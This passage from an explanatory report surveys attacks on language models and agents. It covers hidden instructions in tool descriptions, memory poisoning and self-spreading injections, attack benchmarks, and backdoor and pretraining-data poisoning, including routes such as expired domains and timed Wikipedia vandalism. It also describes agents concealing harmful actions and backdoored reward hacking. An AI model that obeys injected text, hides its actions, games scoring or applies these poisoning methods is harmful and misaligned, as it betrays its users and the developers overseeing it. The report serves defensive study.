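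*MCP Security Notification* (2025), by the security company Invariant Labs, describes an attack that used a tool's description rather than a hostile email or web page. Every MCP tool comes with a written description that tells the model what it does. The model receives the full description, but users typically saw a shortened version. Invariant Labs built a tool that supposedly added two numbers, hid further instructions in its description, and connected the tool to Cursor, a popular coding agent that can read files on its user's computer.

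When the user asked the agent to add numbers, it read a configuration file and a private login key and passed both to the tool as an extra input. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but the approval window did not show the key. In Willison's terms, the tool's description was the untrusted content, and its input was the channel through which the data left.

In a second experiment, Invariant Labs connected an agent to both the fake calculator and a trustworthy email tool. The calculator's description contained false rules about how to send email, and the agent sent the user's messages to the attacker even when the user had named another recipient. The agent never had to run the calculator, so checking which tools it had used would not have revealed the cause.

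MCP was designed on the assumption that tool descriptions are trustworthy, so a patch to Cursor alone could not remove the weakness. Invariant Labs proposed showing users the full descriptions, limiting what one supplier's tools can do with another's data, and locking each tool to the version the user approved so that a supplier could not make a harmless description malicious after approval.

An attacker can sometimes misuse an agent's access without injecting any text. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that in July 2026 the security firm Manifold found a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent. The agent started certain built-in tasks when the user clicked a button, but did not check that the click was real. Any other browser extension could fake a click and make the agent read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw high severity,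 or critical if the user had let the agent act without asking. This too was a demonstration. A model immune to prompt injection would still have been exposed, because Anthropic itself had written the instructions the agent received.

AgentWiki's *lethal trifecta*, which cites a March account by Willison, describes a damaging 2026 attack on Cline, an AI coding tool. The project used an AI agent to sort incoming bug reports, and the agent could run commands and access secrets in the project's build system. An instruction injected into the title of one report began a chain of events in which the attacker stole the credentials for publishing Cline's software and released a malicious package. AgentWiki is a secondary source, so its details should be read with some caution. If they are right, the people at risk included Cline's users, who had no dealings with the agent.

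### Memory and spread

An injected instruction usually stops affecting an agent when the conversation ends and the software clears the context window, but it can last longer if the agent stores it. Brodt and colleagues distinguish two forms of persistence by how the text returns to the context. Text in an old email or shared document returns only when the agent retrieves that item, perhaps because a question matches it. Text in an agent's long-term memory, such as ChatGPT's "memories" feature, returns in every later conversation.

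Researchers demonstrated the stronger form on ChatGPT in September 2024. The user asked ChatGPT to read a web page, which planted an instruction in ChatGPT's memory that made it leak data to the attacker in later conversations. In another demonstration that October, the stored instruction was to keep checking a GitHub page for new orders, so the attacker could change what the assistant did without another injection. Of the 36 cases, only this one and Reprompt, a January 2026 attack on Microsoft Copilot, achieved such remote control through prompts alone. In several others, the attacker used the injection to install ordinary malware and controlled the machine through that.

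This kind of attack is called memory poisoning. Unlike data poisoning, it leaves the model's weights unchanged, and deleting the stored text removes it if someone finds that text. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, warns that a document read today could alter an unrelated session weeks later, with nothing visibly wrong at either point. Chu also cites MINJA, a published attack that succeeded in injecting entries into memory 98.2% of the time, even though the attacker could only send the agent queries. That figure doesn't measure how much harm the stored entries went on to do.

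Injected text can also spread between agents if one agent's output becomes another's input. In the Morris II demonstration of March 2024, an email assistant followed the instructions in a hostile message and copied them into the emails it sent. The recipients' assistants stored those emails, later retrieved them, and then followed and copied the instructions too. AgentHopper, from 2025, spread between coding assistants through shared code repositories.

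Suppose a compromised assistant sends the injected text to *m* others, and a fraction *p* of them obey it and pass it on. Each compromised assistant then compromises *mp* more on average, so the outbreak grows only if *mp* is greater than 1. With 50 recipients, a *p* of just over 2% is enough. This estimate is crude because it assumes that every assistant is equally vulnerable and that nobody notices the attack, but it shows why a low success rate is less reassuring for agents that write to many others.

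Brodt and colleagues use the name "promptware" for prompts that act like malicious software, and divide an attack into seven possible stages:

1. Initial access: the injected text enters the context window.
2. Privilege escalation: the text overcomes the model's refusals or other restrictions, which the paper equates with jailbreaking.
3. Reconnaissance: the compromised agent finds out which data and tools it has.
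4. Persistence: the text survives into later sessions.
5. Command and control: the attacker sends new orders.
6. Lateral movement: the attack reaches other agents, applications or users.
7. Action on the objective: the agent does the harm, such as leaking data or moving money.

An attack can skip stages, and none of the 36 cases used more than five. The paper's breakdown is as follows.

| Period | Cases | Two stages | Three stages | Four stages | Five stages |
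|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 |

By this count, 22 cases reached at least four stages, although the paper's abstract gives the number as "at least twenty-one". None of the three cases from 2023 involved persistence or spread, whereas 12 of the 21 most recent ones involved persistence and eight involved spread. Three cases are too few to establish a trend, and the counts are even weaker evidence about criminals. The paper selects prominent cases and uses its own classification of their stages, and most of the cases are demonstrations by researchers, who have good reason to publish something more elaborate than the last demonstration.

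The number of stages in an attack is also a poor guide to how much harm it does. The clearest financial loss in the collection came from Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet. In November 2024 somebody persuaded it to hand over $47,000 by sending it messages directly, in an attack that didn't persist or spread. But Freysa was a public game that invited people to try this, so even here the victim was not unsuspecting.

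### Testing agents for vulnerability

Case reports show that an attack is possible, but comparing agents requires a standard set of trials. CAISI's hijacking tests used AgentDojo, a simulation in which each trial pairs a user task, such as paying a bill, with an injection task, such as sending money to the attacker. The attacker's text appears where a third party could plausibly have written it, such as in the body of an email.

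The original version has 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks. Debenedetti and colleagues paired every user task with every injection task in the same environment. This gives 629 cases (40 × 6 for the office, 21 × 5 for Slack, 20 × 7 for travel and 16 × 9 for the bank). *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the current number above 900.

AgentDojo reports three rates. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes without an attack. Utility under attack is the share of cases in which the agent completes the user's task despite an injection and without harmful side effects. The targeted attack success rate is the share of cases in which the attacker's goal is met. All three are necessary because an agent that refuses every task would have an attack success rate of zero.

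Debenedetti and colleagues used ordinary code to test whether each attack had succeeded, by checking the simulated environment afterwards to see, for instance, whether money had been transferred. They chose this over a language-model judge because an injection that fooled the agent might fool the judge too.

In their 2024 results, which are now mainly of historical interest, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker ones often obeyed the injection but then failed to carry it out. No attack succeeded on a travel task that required the agent both to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and to email out the user's personal details, because the agent often managed only one. A low attack success rate in any such test can therefore reflect incompetence, and may rise as the model improves.

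AgentDojo's built-in attacks are generic, whereas the Gray Swan competition paid people to invent new ones. Dziemian and colleagues gave competitors 41 scenarios, 18 with agents that call tools, 15 with coding agents and 8 with agents that operate a screen. They hid the models' names from competitors. In most scenarios, an attack had to cause a specific harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. A program checked the action, and a language model scored the reply for concealment.

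Competitors succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate at 0.5%, followed by the smaller Sonnet 4.5 at 1.0% and Haiku 4.5 at 1.3%. OpenAI's GPT-5 models were also among the more resistant. Moonshot's Kimi K2 had a rate of 4.8%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest at 8.5%. Developers have since replaced most of these models, so the spread is now more useful than the individual figures. General capability did not explain the differences well. The correlation between a model's score on a hard science test and its attack success rate was weak (*r* = −0.31) and not statistically significant, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had almost the same science score despite their different attack success rates. Dziemian and colleagues attribute more of the difference to how each developer trains its models.

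Claude Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of attempts, but competitors still attacked it successfully in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

The rates are also lower because an attack counts as successful only if the agent's reply conceals it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in roughly 16% of attempts, and its reply met the concealment criteria in about 53% of those, which gives the reported 8.5%. In the other 47% or so, the agent still took the harmful action, though the user might have noticed something in the reply.

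The organisers then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model, while none of the attacks that had succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. One family of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. An attacker who doesn't know which model a company uses may therefore do well to develop attacks against the most resistant one.

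The competition is now held regularly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds up to August 2026 and describes a three-week contest with large prizes for injections against complete commercial agents.

### What the tests leave out

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are in a single turn. Competitors could read the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to cause, and the organisers had asked vendors to switch off any separate filters. Real attackers seldom have these advantages. But "upper bound" is still too strong, because the averages include everyone's failed experiments, even those of beginners. Once somebody had found an attack that worked on a Claude or GPT model, it worked again at least half the time. Competitors also had only one turn to influence the agent, so the results don't cover attacks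 that build up over several exchanges.

Most tests also put the attacker's text in only one kind of place. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, ran AgentDojo on 13 models with identical text in either a tool's output or its description, the route that Invariant Labs had used. The attack success rate for Gemini 3 Flash was 8.8% with the text in the output and 74.6% with it in the description. For GPT-4.1, the rate fell from 54.9% to 6.8%. In 35 of the 78 possible pairs of models, which model was safer depended on where the text was placed, so a buyer comparing two models could easily have picked the wrong one. For most models, testing only tool outputs, as is usual, understated the higher of the two rates only slightly. The median gap was 1.4 percentage points, and the mean was 9.1, mostly because of a few models.

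The standard attacks in AgentDojo are also rather conspicuous, since they immediately demand something unrelated to the user's task. In *CODEL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) rewrote 48 of them to fit the agent's work better, without changing the attacker's goals. Success rates rose against every defence they tried, in one case from 8.3% to 54.2%. With only 48 cases the exact figures are uncertain, but a rise of that size suggests the defence had learned to recognise the style of the benchmark's attacks.

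AgentDyn, a newer benchmark that *StepGuard* (2026) uses alongside AgentDojo, has longer tasks. It also includes helpful instructions from third parties, so an agent cannot do well by ignoring every instruction it finds in data.

Attacks that persist from one session to the next are still largely unmeasured. Chu surveyed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark that tests them. AgentDojo's original design did not even cover a user giving the agent several tasks in a row without clearing its context, in which case an injected instruction could take effect during a later task that provides the tools it needs. The evidence that memory poisoning works on commercial agents therefore consists mostly of individual demonstrations, which do not show how often it would succeed or which agents resist it best.

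## How training-data poisoning works

An attacker who poisons training data needs no access to the model, because the developer's own training procedure changes the weights. If the developer finds and deletes the poisoned examples after training, the model has still learned from them, whereas deleting an injected instruction from an agent's context and memory ends its influence.

### One optimisation inside another

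Suppose a developer has a set *D* of clean examples, and an attacker adds a set *P* of poisoned ones, up to a budget of *b*. The developer trains on both without knowing which are which. Training looks for the weights θ with the lowest loss *L*, a number that measures how badly the model predicts its training data. The attacker cares about a different number, *A*, which measures how closely the finished model behaves as the attacker wants. In symbols, the attacker's problem is

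max<sub>*P*</sub> *A*(θ<sub>*P*</sub>), where θ<sub>*P*</sub> = argmin<sub>θ</sub> *L*(θ; *D* ∪ *P*) and |*P*| ≤ *b*.

The attacker looks for the small set of examples, *P*, that makes the developer's best model, θ<sub>*P*</sub>, as useful to the attacker as possible. The developer's problem is nested inside the attacker's, because the attacker can only judge a choice of *P* by the model that training with it would produce.

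Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, write the inner problem as a mixture. If a share ε of the data is poisoned, the developer minimises

(1 − ε) *L*<sub>clean</sub>(θ) + ε *L*<sub>poison</sub>(θ).

If ε is one in a million, the second term hardly counts, so a model that could reduce one term only by increasing the other would learn almost nothing from the poison. But a large model can often reduce both if the poisoned examples involve inputs that almost never appear in the clean data.

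Solving the attacker's problem exactly would require retraining the model for every candidate set *P*. This is infeasible for a language model, so researchers choose the poisoned examples by judgement and measure the effect. A better-chosen set might have a larger effect with fewer examples.

### What the attacker wants

Availability poisoning makes a model perform worse overall. The classic method is to mislabel training examples, as *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) notes. Targeted poisoning changes the model's behaviour on a chosen subject and leaves its other behaviour unchanged. In an experiment by Zhang, Rando and colleagues (*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, 2024), poisoning made language models favour one brand over another, regardless of who was asking.

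Backdoor poisoning adds a trigger, which can be a word, a writing style or a kind of sentence structure. In the notation of *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), *g*(*x*, *t*) is an input *x* with the trigger *t* applied. The attacker wants the model to give a response of the attacker's choosing to *g*(*x*, *t*) and its normal response to *x*. Backdoors are hard to notice because a developer who tests the model without the trigger sees nothing unusual.

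These categories overlap. Many experiments use a "denial-of-service" backdoor, which makes a model produce gibberish when the trigger is present. This reduces availability, but only for inputs that contain the trigger. Researchers like this backdoor because it is harmless and easy to measure.

The amount of poison affects general damage and backdoors differently. Halder and colleagues studied general damage by corrupting a share ε of the pretraining data and measuring perplexity on clean text. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. Its relative increase was roughly *C*ε<sup>*a*</sup>, where *C* and *a* are constants fitted to the results.

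If everything varied smoothly with ε, the share of data that is poisoned, theory would give *a* = 2, meaning that damage grows with the square of ε. A model trained on clean data sits at a minimum of the loss. Poison moves the weights by a distance proportional to ε, and near a minimum the loss rises with the square of that distance. Halving the poison would then cut the damage to a quarter. In the actual runs, *a* was not a whole number and changed with the model's size and the length of training, so the smooth theory is incomplete. Still, general damage depends on the share of data that is poisoned, so an attacker who wants to cause a lot of general damage needs to poison a large share of the data.

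### Early attacks

In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), Biggio, Nelson and Laskov attacked support vector machines, which are classifiers that separate two classes with a boundary. They solved the two-level problem more or less directly, by moving a poisoned point in the direction that most increased the classifier's errors. According to *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a single point raised the error rate on handwritten digits to between 15% and 20%. The attacker had to know the training data and the algorithm.

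Early poisoning attacks aimed to cause general damage. Backdoors came a few years later, from image recognition. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) traces them to methods such as BadNets, which Gu and colleagues introduced in 2017. BadNets put a trigger into some of the training images so that the network would give wrong results when the trigger appeared again.

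### How a few examples install a backdoor

Each training step moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The adjustment is larger for examples the model predicts poorly. A poisoned example pairs a trigger with a response to which the model assigns a low probability, so at first it produces a large adjustment.

A simplified example shows why clean data may not undo the poisoning. Let *z* be 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is absent, and let a single weight *w* add *wz* to the model's score for the attacker's response. Each training example then changes *w* in proportion to *z*. Clean examples have *z* = 0 and leave *w* unchanged, while every poisoned example pushes it in the same direction. The final value of *w* therefore depends on the number of poisoned examples, not the number of clean ones. Because *wz* is zero when the trigger is absent, the model also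 behaves normally on ordinary inputs.

In real language models, the weights that respond to the trigger also serve other purposes, and training on clean data changes them for unrelated reasons. Clean data should therefore weaken a backdoor gradually rather than erase it at once.

Poisoning often has to change little in a model, because the model can already do what the attacker wants. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) examined models in which a trigger switches the output to another language. It identified the ten attention heads most involved in processing the trigger and the ten most involved in choosing the output language. Between three and six heads were on both lists, depending on the model. The trigger apparently used components that the model had already developed for ordinary multilingual text.

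Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, give an exact analysis of a much simpler system, a single artificial neuron that sorts inputs into two classes. If a share π of one class is poisoned, accuracy on clean inputs changes only in proportion to π². Poisoning one in a thousand examples of that class changes accuracy by on the order of one in a million, too little for an accuracy test to detect.

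The theory also predicts how strong the trigger must be, meaning how much it must change the input. For a model that cannot learn new features, the required strength grows as π<sup>−1/2</sup>, so an attacker with a hundredth of the poison needs a trigger ten times as strong. If the neuron can learn features, it develops a detector for the trigger, and the required strength grows only as π<sup>−1/4</sup>. The same attacker then needs a trigger about 3.2 times as strong. Experiments with neural networks on small image datasets showed the same gap. So the ability to learn features, which makes neural networks useful, also makes them easier to attack. But the theory predicts that enough clean data will make a trigger of fixed strength ineffective, and experiments on language models suggest otherwise.

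### A share of the data or a number of documents

Research on poisoned pretraining used to measure how much an attacker could poison as a percentage of the training data. Zhang and colleagues mostly assumed 0.1%. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, then fine-tuned them on clean data to be helpful and harmless. Besides the gibberish backdoor and the change of brand preference, they tried a backdoor that made the model repeat private text from its context and one that made it comply with harmful requests. After fine-tuning, the backdoor for harmful requests had no measurable effect on safety, but the other three attacks persisted. The gibberish backdoor still worked when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned.

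Large models look fairly safe when the amount of poison an attacker needs is measured as a percentage of the training data. At 0.1%, an attacker would need a billion tokens to poison a model trained on a trillion.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption by varying the amount of clean data while keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for making the best use of a given amount of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, giving eight combinations of model size and data amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset and trained each setup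 three times, for 72 models in all.

The backdoor was again designed to make the model produce gibberish when it saw the trigger. To test it, the researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the outputs. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack because the text was visibly degraded by that point. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The backdoor also appeared at a similar stage of training in small and large models, especially with 500 poisoned documents, even though the large models had been trained on far more clean text by then.

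The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The largest model, with 13 billion weights, trained on about 260 billion tokens, so those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training data. They made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's. Under the 0.1% assumption, an attacker would have needed 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of that length, to poison the largest model.

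The two papers conflict less than their percentages suggest. Zhang and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, so a given percentage always meant the same number of poisoned tokens, and their results could not show whether the percentage or the number mattered. Their gibberish backdoor was clearly effective from 0.001%, or one million tokens, but not at 0.0001%, or 100,000. Souly and colleagues' threshold lies between 168,000 tokens (100 documents) and 420,000. The comparison is rough, because the documents differed in length and Zhang and colleagues measured the effect after fine-tuning. Still, both sets of results are compatible with a backdoor needing a few hundred thousand poisoned tokens.

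Souly and colleagues repeated the test with a different behaviour, switching from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from its halfway point and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. The success rate, here the share of triggered outputs that changed language, again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had been trained on. Strings that merely resembled the trigger did not cause the switch.

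Training processes examples in batches and adjusts the weights once per batch. When a batch contained many poisoned examples, the attack needed more of them in total. The researchers suggest that a model has to take a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data, regardless of how many poisoned examples each step contains. This hypothesis fits the toy case above, where the backdoor grows with repeated pushes in one direction.

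The pattern also held in fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack success rate, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned through the company's public service, behaved the same way.

Once the German backdoor in Pythia worked almost every time, the researchers trained the model on clean text alone for at least 1,700 more steps, which slowly lowered the backdoor's success rate. How fast it fell depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data, but with only three cases to compare, they drew no general rule.

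### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that adding clean data to a poisoned fine-tuning set sometimes helps the attacker, which means that backdoors don't depend only on the number of poisoned examples. Their November paper, *Homeopathic Learning: Diluting poisoned fine-tuning data can strengthen its effect*, mostly uses Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights.

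The main experiment used a harmless trait, answering in German. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 5,000 poisoned examples of a narrow task with numbers, all with the same trigger. None of the examples contained German, but a model can pick up a trait from the output of another copy of itself, even on an unrelated task. This is called subliminal learning. After training on the poisoned examples alone, the model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean examples of the same task, it answered in German 72% of the time with the trigger and never without it.

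Longer training on the poison alone did not produce the effect, and 20 times as much poison without clean data gave a rate of at most 4%. When the researchers fixed the total at 30,000 examples, the rate was highest, 58.7%, with 30% of them poisoned, and zero with all or none poisoned. The smaller Gemma 3 4B reached 98.7% with the most clean data.

Clarke and colleagues explain this as a problem of attribution. In the poisoned examples, the task and the trigger always occur together, so the data can't show which of them goes with the trait. Training mostly links the trait to the task, because the task is more prominent. The trait then stays hidden in ordinary conversation, where the task does not come up. Clean examples contain the task without the trait, which makes the trigger the better predictor of the trait.

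Their simple statistical model gives the fraction *T* of the trait that appears when the trigger is present:

*T* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*<sub>p</sub> + *c*/(*a* + *q* *n*<sub>c</sub>)).

Here *n*<sub>p</sub> and *n*<sub>c</sub> are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants *a* and *c* represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the paper's illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, *T* is 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean data, and 76% when 100,000 clean examples of the same task are added.

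As the amount of similar clean data grows, the last term disappears and *T* approaches 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*<sub>p</sub>), which depends only on the number of poisoned examples. This could reconcile the two papers. Pretraining data already contains a vast amount of ordinary text without the trigger, so adding more would change little. In their fine-tuning tests, Souly and colleagues also matched every poisoned example with a harmful request without the trigger, which the model was meant to refuse, so the data included the useful contrast at every level of dilution. Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining, so this is only a plausible reading.

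The type of clean data mattered a great deal. General instruction data had no such effect in the German experiment but had some in another, on "reward hacking", where a model games the way a task is scored. In that experiment, with the trigger present, 6.7% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned after training on poisoned examples alone, compared with 15.7% when clean answers to similar tasks made up four-fifths of the data. The original model's rate was 4.3%. The researchers recorded each run at its peak, so these figures somewhat overstate the attack's strength. A small image classifier showed the same pattern, with errors on triggered images rising from 9.8% to 60.5%.

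The effect has limits. Even with 100,000 clean examples, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn the trait. Gemma learned it without any clean data once it had about 50,000 poisoned examples, which the formula does not explain. When the poison became so sparse that a typical batch contained none, further dilution began to weaken the effect. Both language models are small, and nearly all the experiments used a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. Nobody yet knows whether the effect appears in larger models or in data that an attacker doesn't fully control.

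Clarke and colleagues also cite earlier work in which clean data weakened the attack. For example, researchers who poisoned the human preference data used in reinforcement learning could not install a general-purpose backdoor without poisoning at least about 5% of it. The fixed count therefore describes some kinds of poisoning well, but not all.

### Are larger models easier to poison?

Souly and colleagues conclude that attacks become easier as models grow. Larger models train on more data, but a successful attack needs about the same number of poisoned documents. A larger collection of web text also gives an attacker more places to put them, though this depends on how carefully developers select their data. The conclusion requires only that the number of poisoned documents needed stays about the same, not that a larger model learns more from each one. For the conclusion to matter in practice,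 this must also hold for harmful behaviours, in models as large as those companies sell, and through the training that follows pretraining.

Producing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could train into a model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the result does not show that 250 documents would be enough to train a leading model to do something as complex as stealing data, and two experiments from autumn 2026 support this.

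In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights to make a harmful tool call when a trigger was present. They did this in 161 runs, varying the amounts of poisoned and clean data separately, and counted a backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but more were needed. No backdoor was installed with fewer than 750, even when they made up almost half the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. Chance played a large part near the threshold, where four runs that differed only in their random seed had success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

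Clean data also kept the backdoor hidden in these runs. When clean examples were at least as numerous as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 models with a working backdoor made the harmful call on no more than 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned only the pretraining data. They then turned the models into command-line agents through fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, all on clean data. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a command that runs an attacker's program. The largest model, with 0.1% of its pretraining data poisoned, issued the command on 50.9% of attempts when given the more effective of two kinds of trigger. It did so at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test prompts.

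At that rate, the poison amounted to roughly half a million documents. Poisoning with fewer documents was much less effective, and the success rate was zero in all five runs with 250 documents. The table shows the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts succeeded, using the less effective trigger. Each model was trained on about 25 tokens of text per weight.

| Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion weights | 1.7 billion weights | 4 billion weights |
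|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0% | 0% | not tested |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | not tested | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |

With 50,000 documents, the middle model was far more vulnerable than the other two, whereas the figures in each row would be similar if success depended only on the number of poisoned documents. Every figure comes from a single training run, and repeated runs of this attack varied widely, so chance may account for much of the 20.8%. Still, the results show that the 250-document figure for gibberish does not simply carry over to harmful actions, at least with this design of poison.

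The evidence on whether larger models are easier to poison is mixed. When Hu and colleagues gave all three models the same 100 billion tokens with the same 0.1% of poison, the success rate for the more effective trigger, again over 32 attempts, was 13.1% in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. The amount and share of poison were both constant, so here the larger models learned more from the same poison. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, had earlier reached a similar conclusion for fine-tuning. But *ToxScreen* (2026), which covers models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights, found no steady trend. A backdoor that changed the sentiment of the output worked at 1, 4, 8 and 12 billion weights but failed at 7 and 70 billion. One that stopped a model refusing requests was strong at 8 and 12 billion and weak at 4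 billion and below.

Souly and colleagues' largest pretrained model was much smaller than today's leading ones. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of French and English models, including a larger one, whose developers put two harmless triggers into the real pretraining data. Each poisoned example appeared only once among trillions of tokens. Both triggers worked more than 98% of the time in the models with 8 billion and 24 billion weights, and more than 89% of the time in the one with 1.5 billion. Long training on clean text evidently does not protect a larger model. But the poisoned share was 0.0025% at 8 billion weights and 0.005% at 24 billion, or 25 million and 50 million tokens per trillion. That is at least 60 times the 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' experiment, so *Gaperon* doesn't show that a few hundred documents would have been enough.

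Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive safety training. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary safety fine-tuning removed the backdoor meant to produce harmful answers. They suspected that their models, which had seen only about 5% of a full pretraining run, were too weak to learn such a complicated pattern properly. A stronger model might have kept it. In Hu and colleagues' largest model, later training barely affected the backdoor. The success rate over 32 attempts was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning.

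In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend with size. They used poison without a trigger to make models favour one company over a competitor, then fine-tuned the models on clean conversations. A model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the bias from pretraining, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. The poisoned share of the training text was the same at every size. Because the larger models trained on more text, the largest received about 20 times as much poison as the smallest, yet it lost a larger share of the bias.

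The difference may come from the trigger. Clean conversations can correct an opinion that affects ordinary answers, but they seldom contain a trigger, so training on them does little to change how the model responds to one. Zhang and colleagues tested both kinds of poison on the same model sizes with the same budget, but their results neither confirm this explanation nor rule it out. Larger models seemed more vulnerable to the backdoor that made them repeat private text, while the other attacks, with or without a trigger, showed no clear pattern with size. Graf and colleagues also tested only small models.

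Zhang and colleagues proposed that developers settle such questions by adding harmless backdoors to their real training runs and checking whether they survive. The developers of *Apertus* (2025), an open multilingual model, have done the first part. They added 50 harmless poisoned conversations to the pretraining data, twice each, to study whether the effect lasts through realistic later training.

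## How poisoned data reaches a model and how it is detected

In most poisoning experiments, researchers put the poisoned examples into the training set themselves. A real attacker has to plant them in a source the developer uses and hope that nobody removes them before training. The main sources are the public web, the examples and ratings that people supply for later training, and text written by other models.

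### The public web

By 2023 researchers had published hundreds of papers on what poisoned data could do to a model, but few on how an attacker would get it into a dataset collected from the web. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues found two ways to do this that were cheap at the time (*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, 2023).

The first involved datasets of captioned images. Because of size, privacy and copyright concerns, their makers published only a list of web addresses and captions, and anyone who wanted the images had to download them themselves. The images could change after the list was published, because domain names expire and whoever buys an expired one controls what its addresses return. For less than $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset studied. In LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. The researchers bought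 a few expired domains, served no images from them, and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

To test whether so few images would matter, the researchers replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the total) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on it. The attack made the model mislabel a chosen picture in 60% of cases. An attacker could not alter the captions, so the researchers used only images that already had suitable captions and were hosted on domains that cost at most $1,000 in total.

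The second weakness was in Wikipedia. Dataset builders use periodic copies of the site, and a copy preserves any vandalism present when it was made, even though volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes. The copying also followed a predictable schedule. Carlini and colleagues, who made no edits themselves, estimated that an attacker could have got malicious edits into the copies of 6.5% of English articles, and a median of 8.2% across other languages, though they expected blocks on abusive accounts to keep the real figure much lower.

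They also searched two of the image datasets for signs that somebody had already used the expired-domain attack, and found none.

Six datasets then added hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from files. Any change to a file changes its hash, so a user can check that a downloaded image is the one the dataset's makers saw. Carlini and colleagues added this check as an option in the most popular download tool. However, three large datasets released after the first version of their paper did not include hashes.

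Text collections such as FineWeb largely avoid the problem of changing addresses because they distribute the text itself. They still contain whatever was on a page when the crawler, the program that collects pages, visited it. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of FineWeb comes from state media, meaning outlets that a government owns, funds or heavily influences. In 2025 these made up only 0.19% of English pages. Outlets without editorial independence supplied 93% of those state-media pages, up from 39% in 2013. The latest rise came mainly from independent broadcasters blocking crawlers, so the data shifted without an attack. The category of outlets without editorial independence now includes Voice of America, so not all of them are hostile to the West.

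State media had a much larger share in languages with little text online, supplying 17.8% of all Uyghur pages and 7.8% of Belarusian ones. More than half of these state-media pages came from controlled outlets. Li and colleagues cite an experiment by Waight and colleagues (2026) in which further pretraining on media coordinated by the Chinese state made models more favourable to the Chinese government. A publisher who wanted to influence models could use the same route, although publishing propaganda for human readers is not itself data poisoning.

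### Human suppliers and other models

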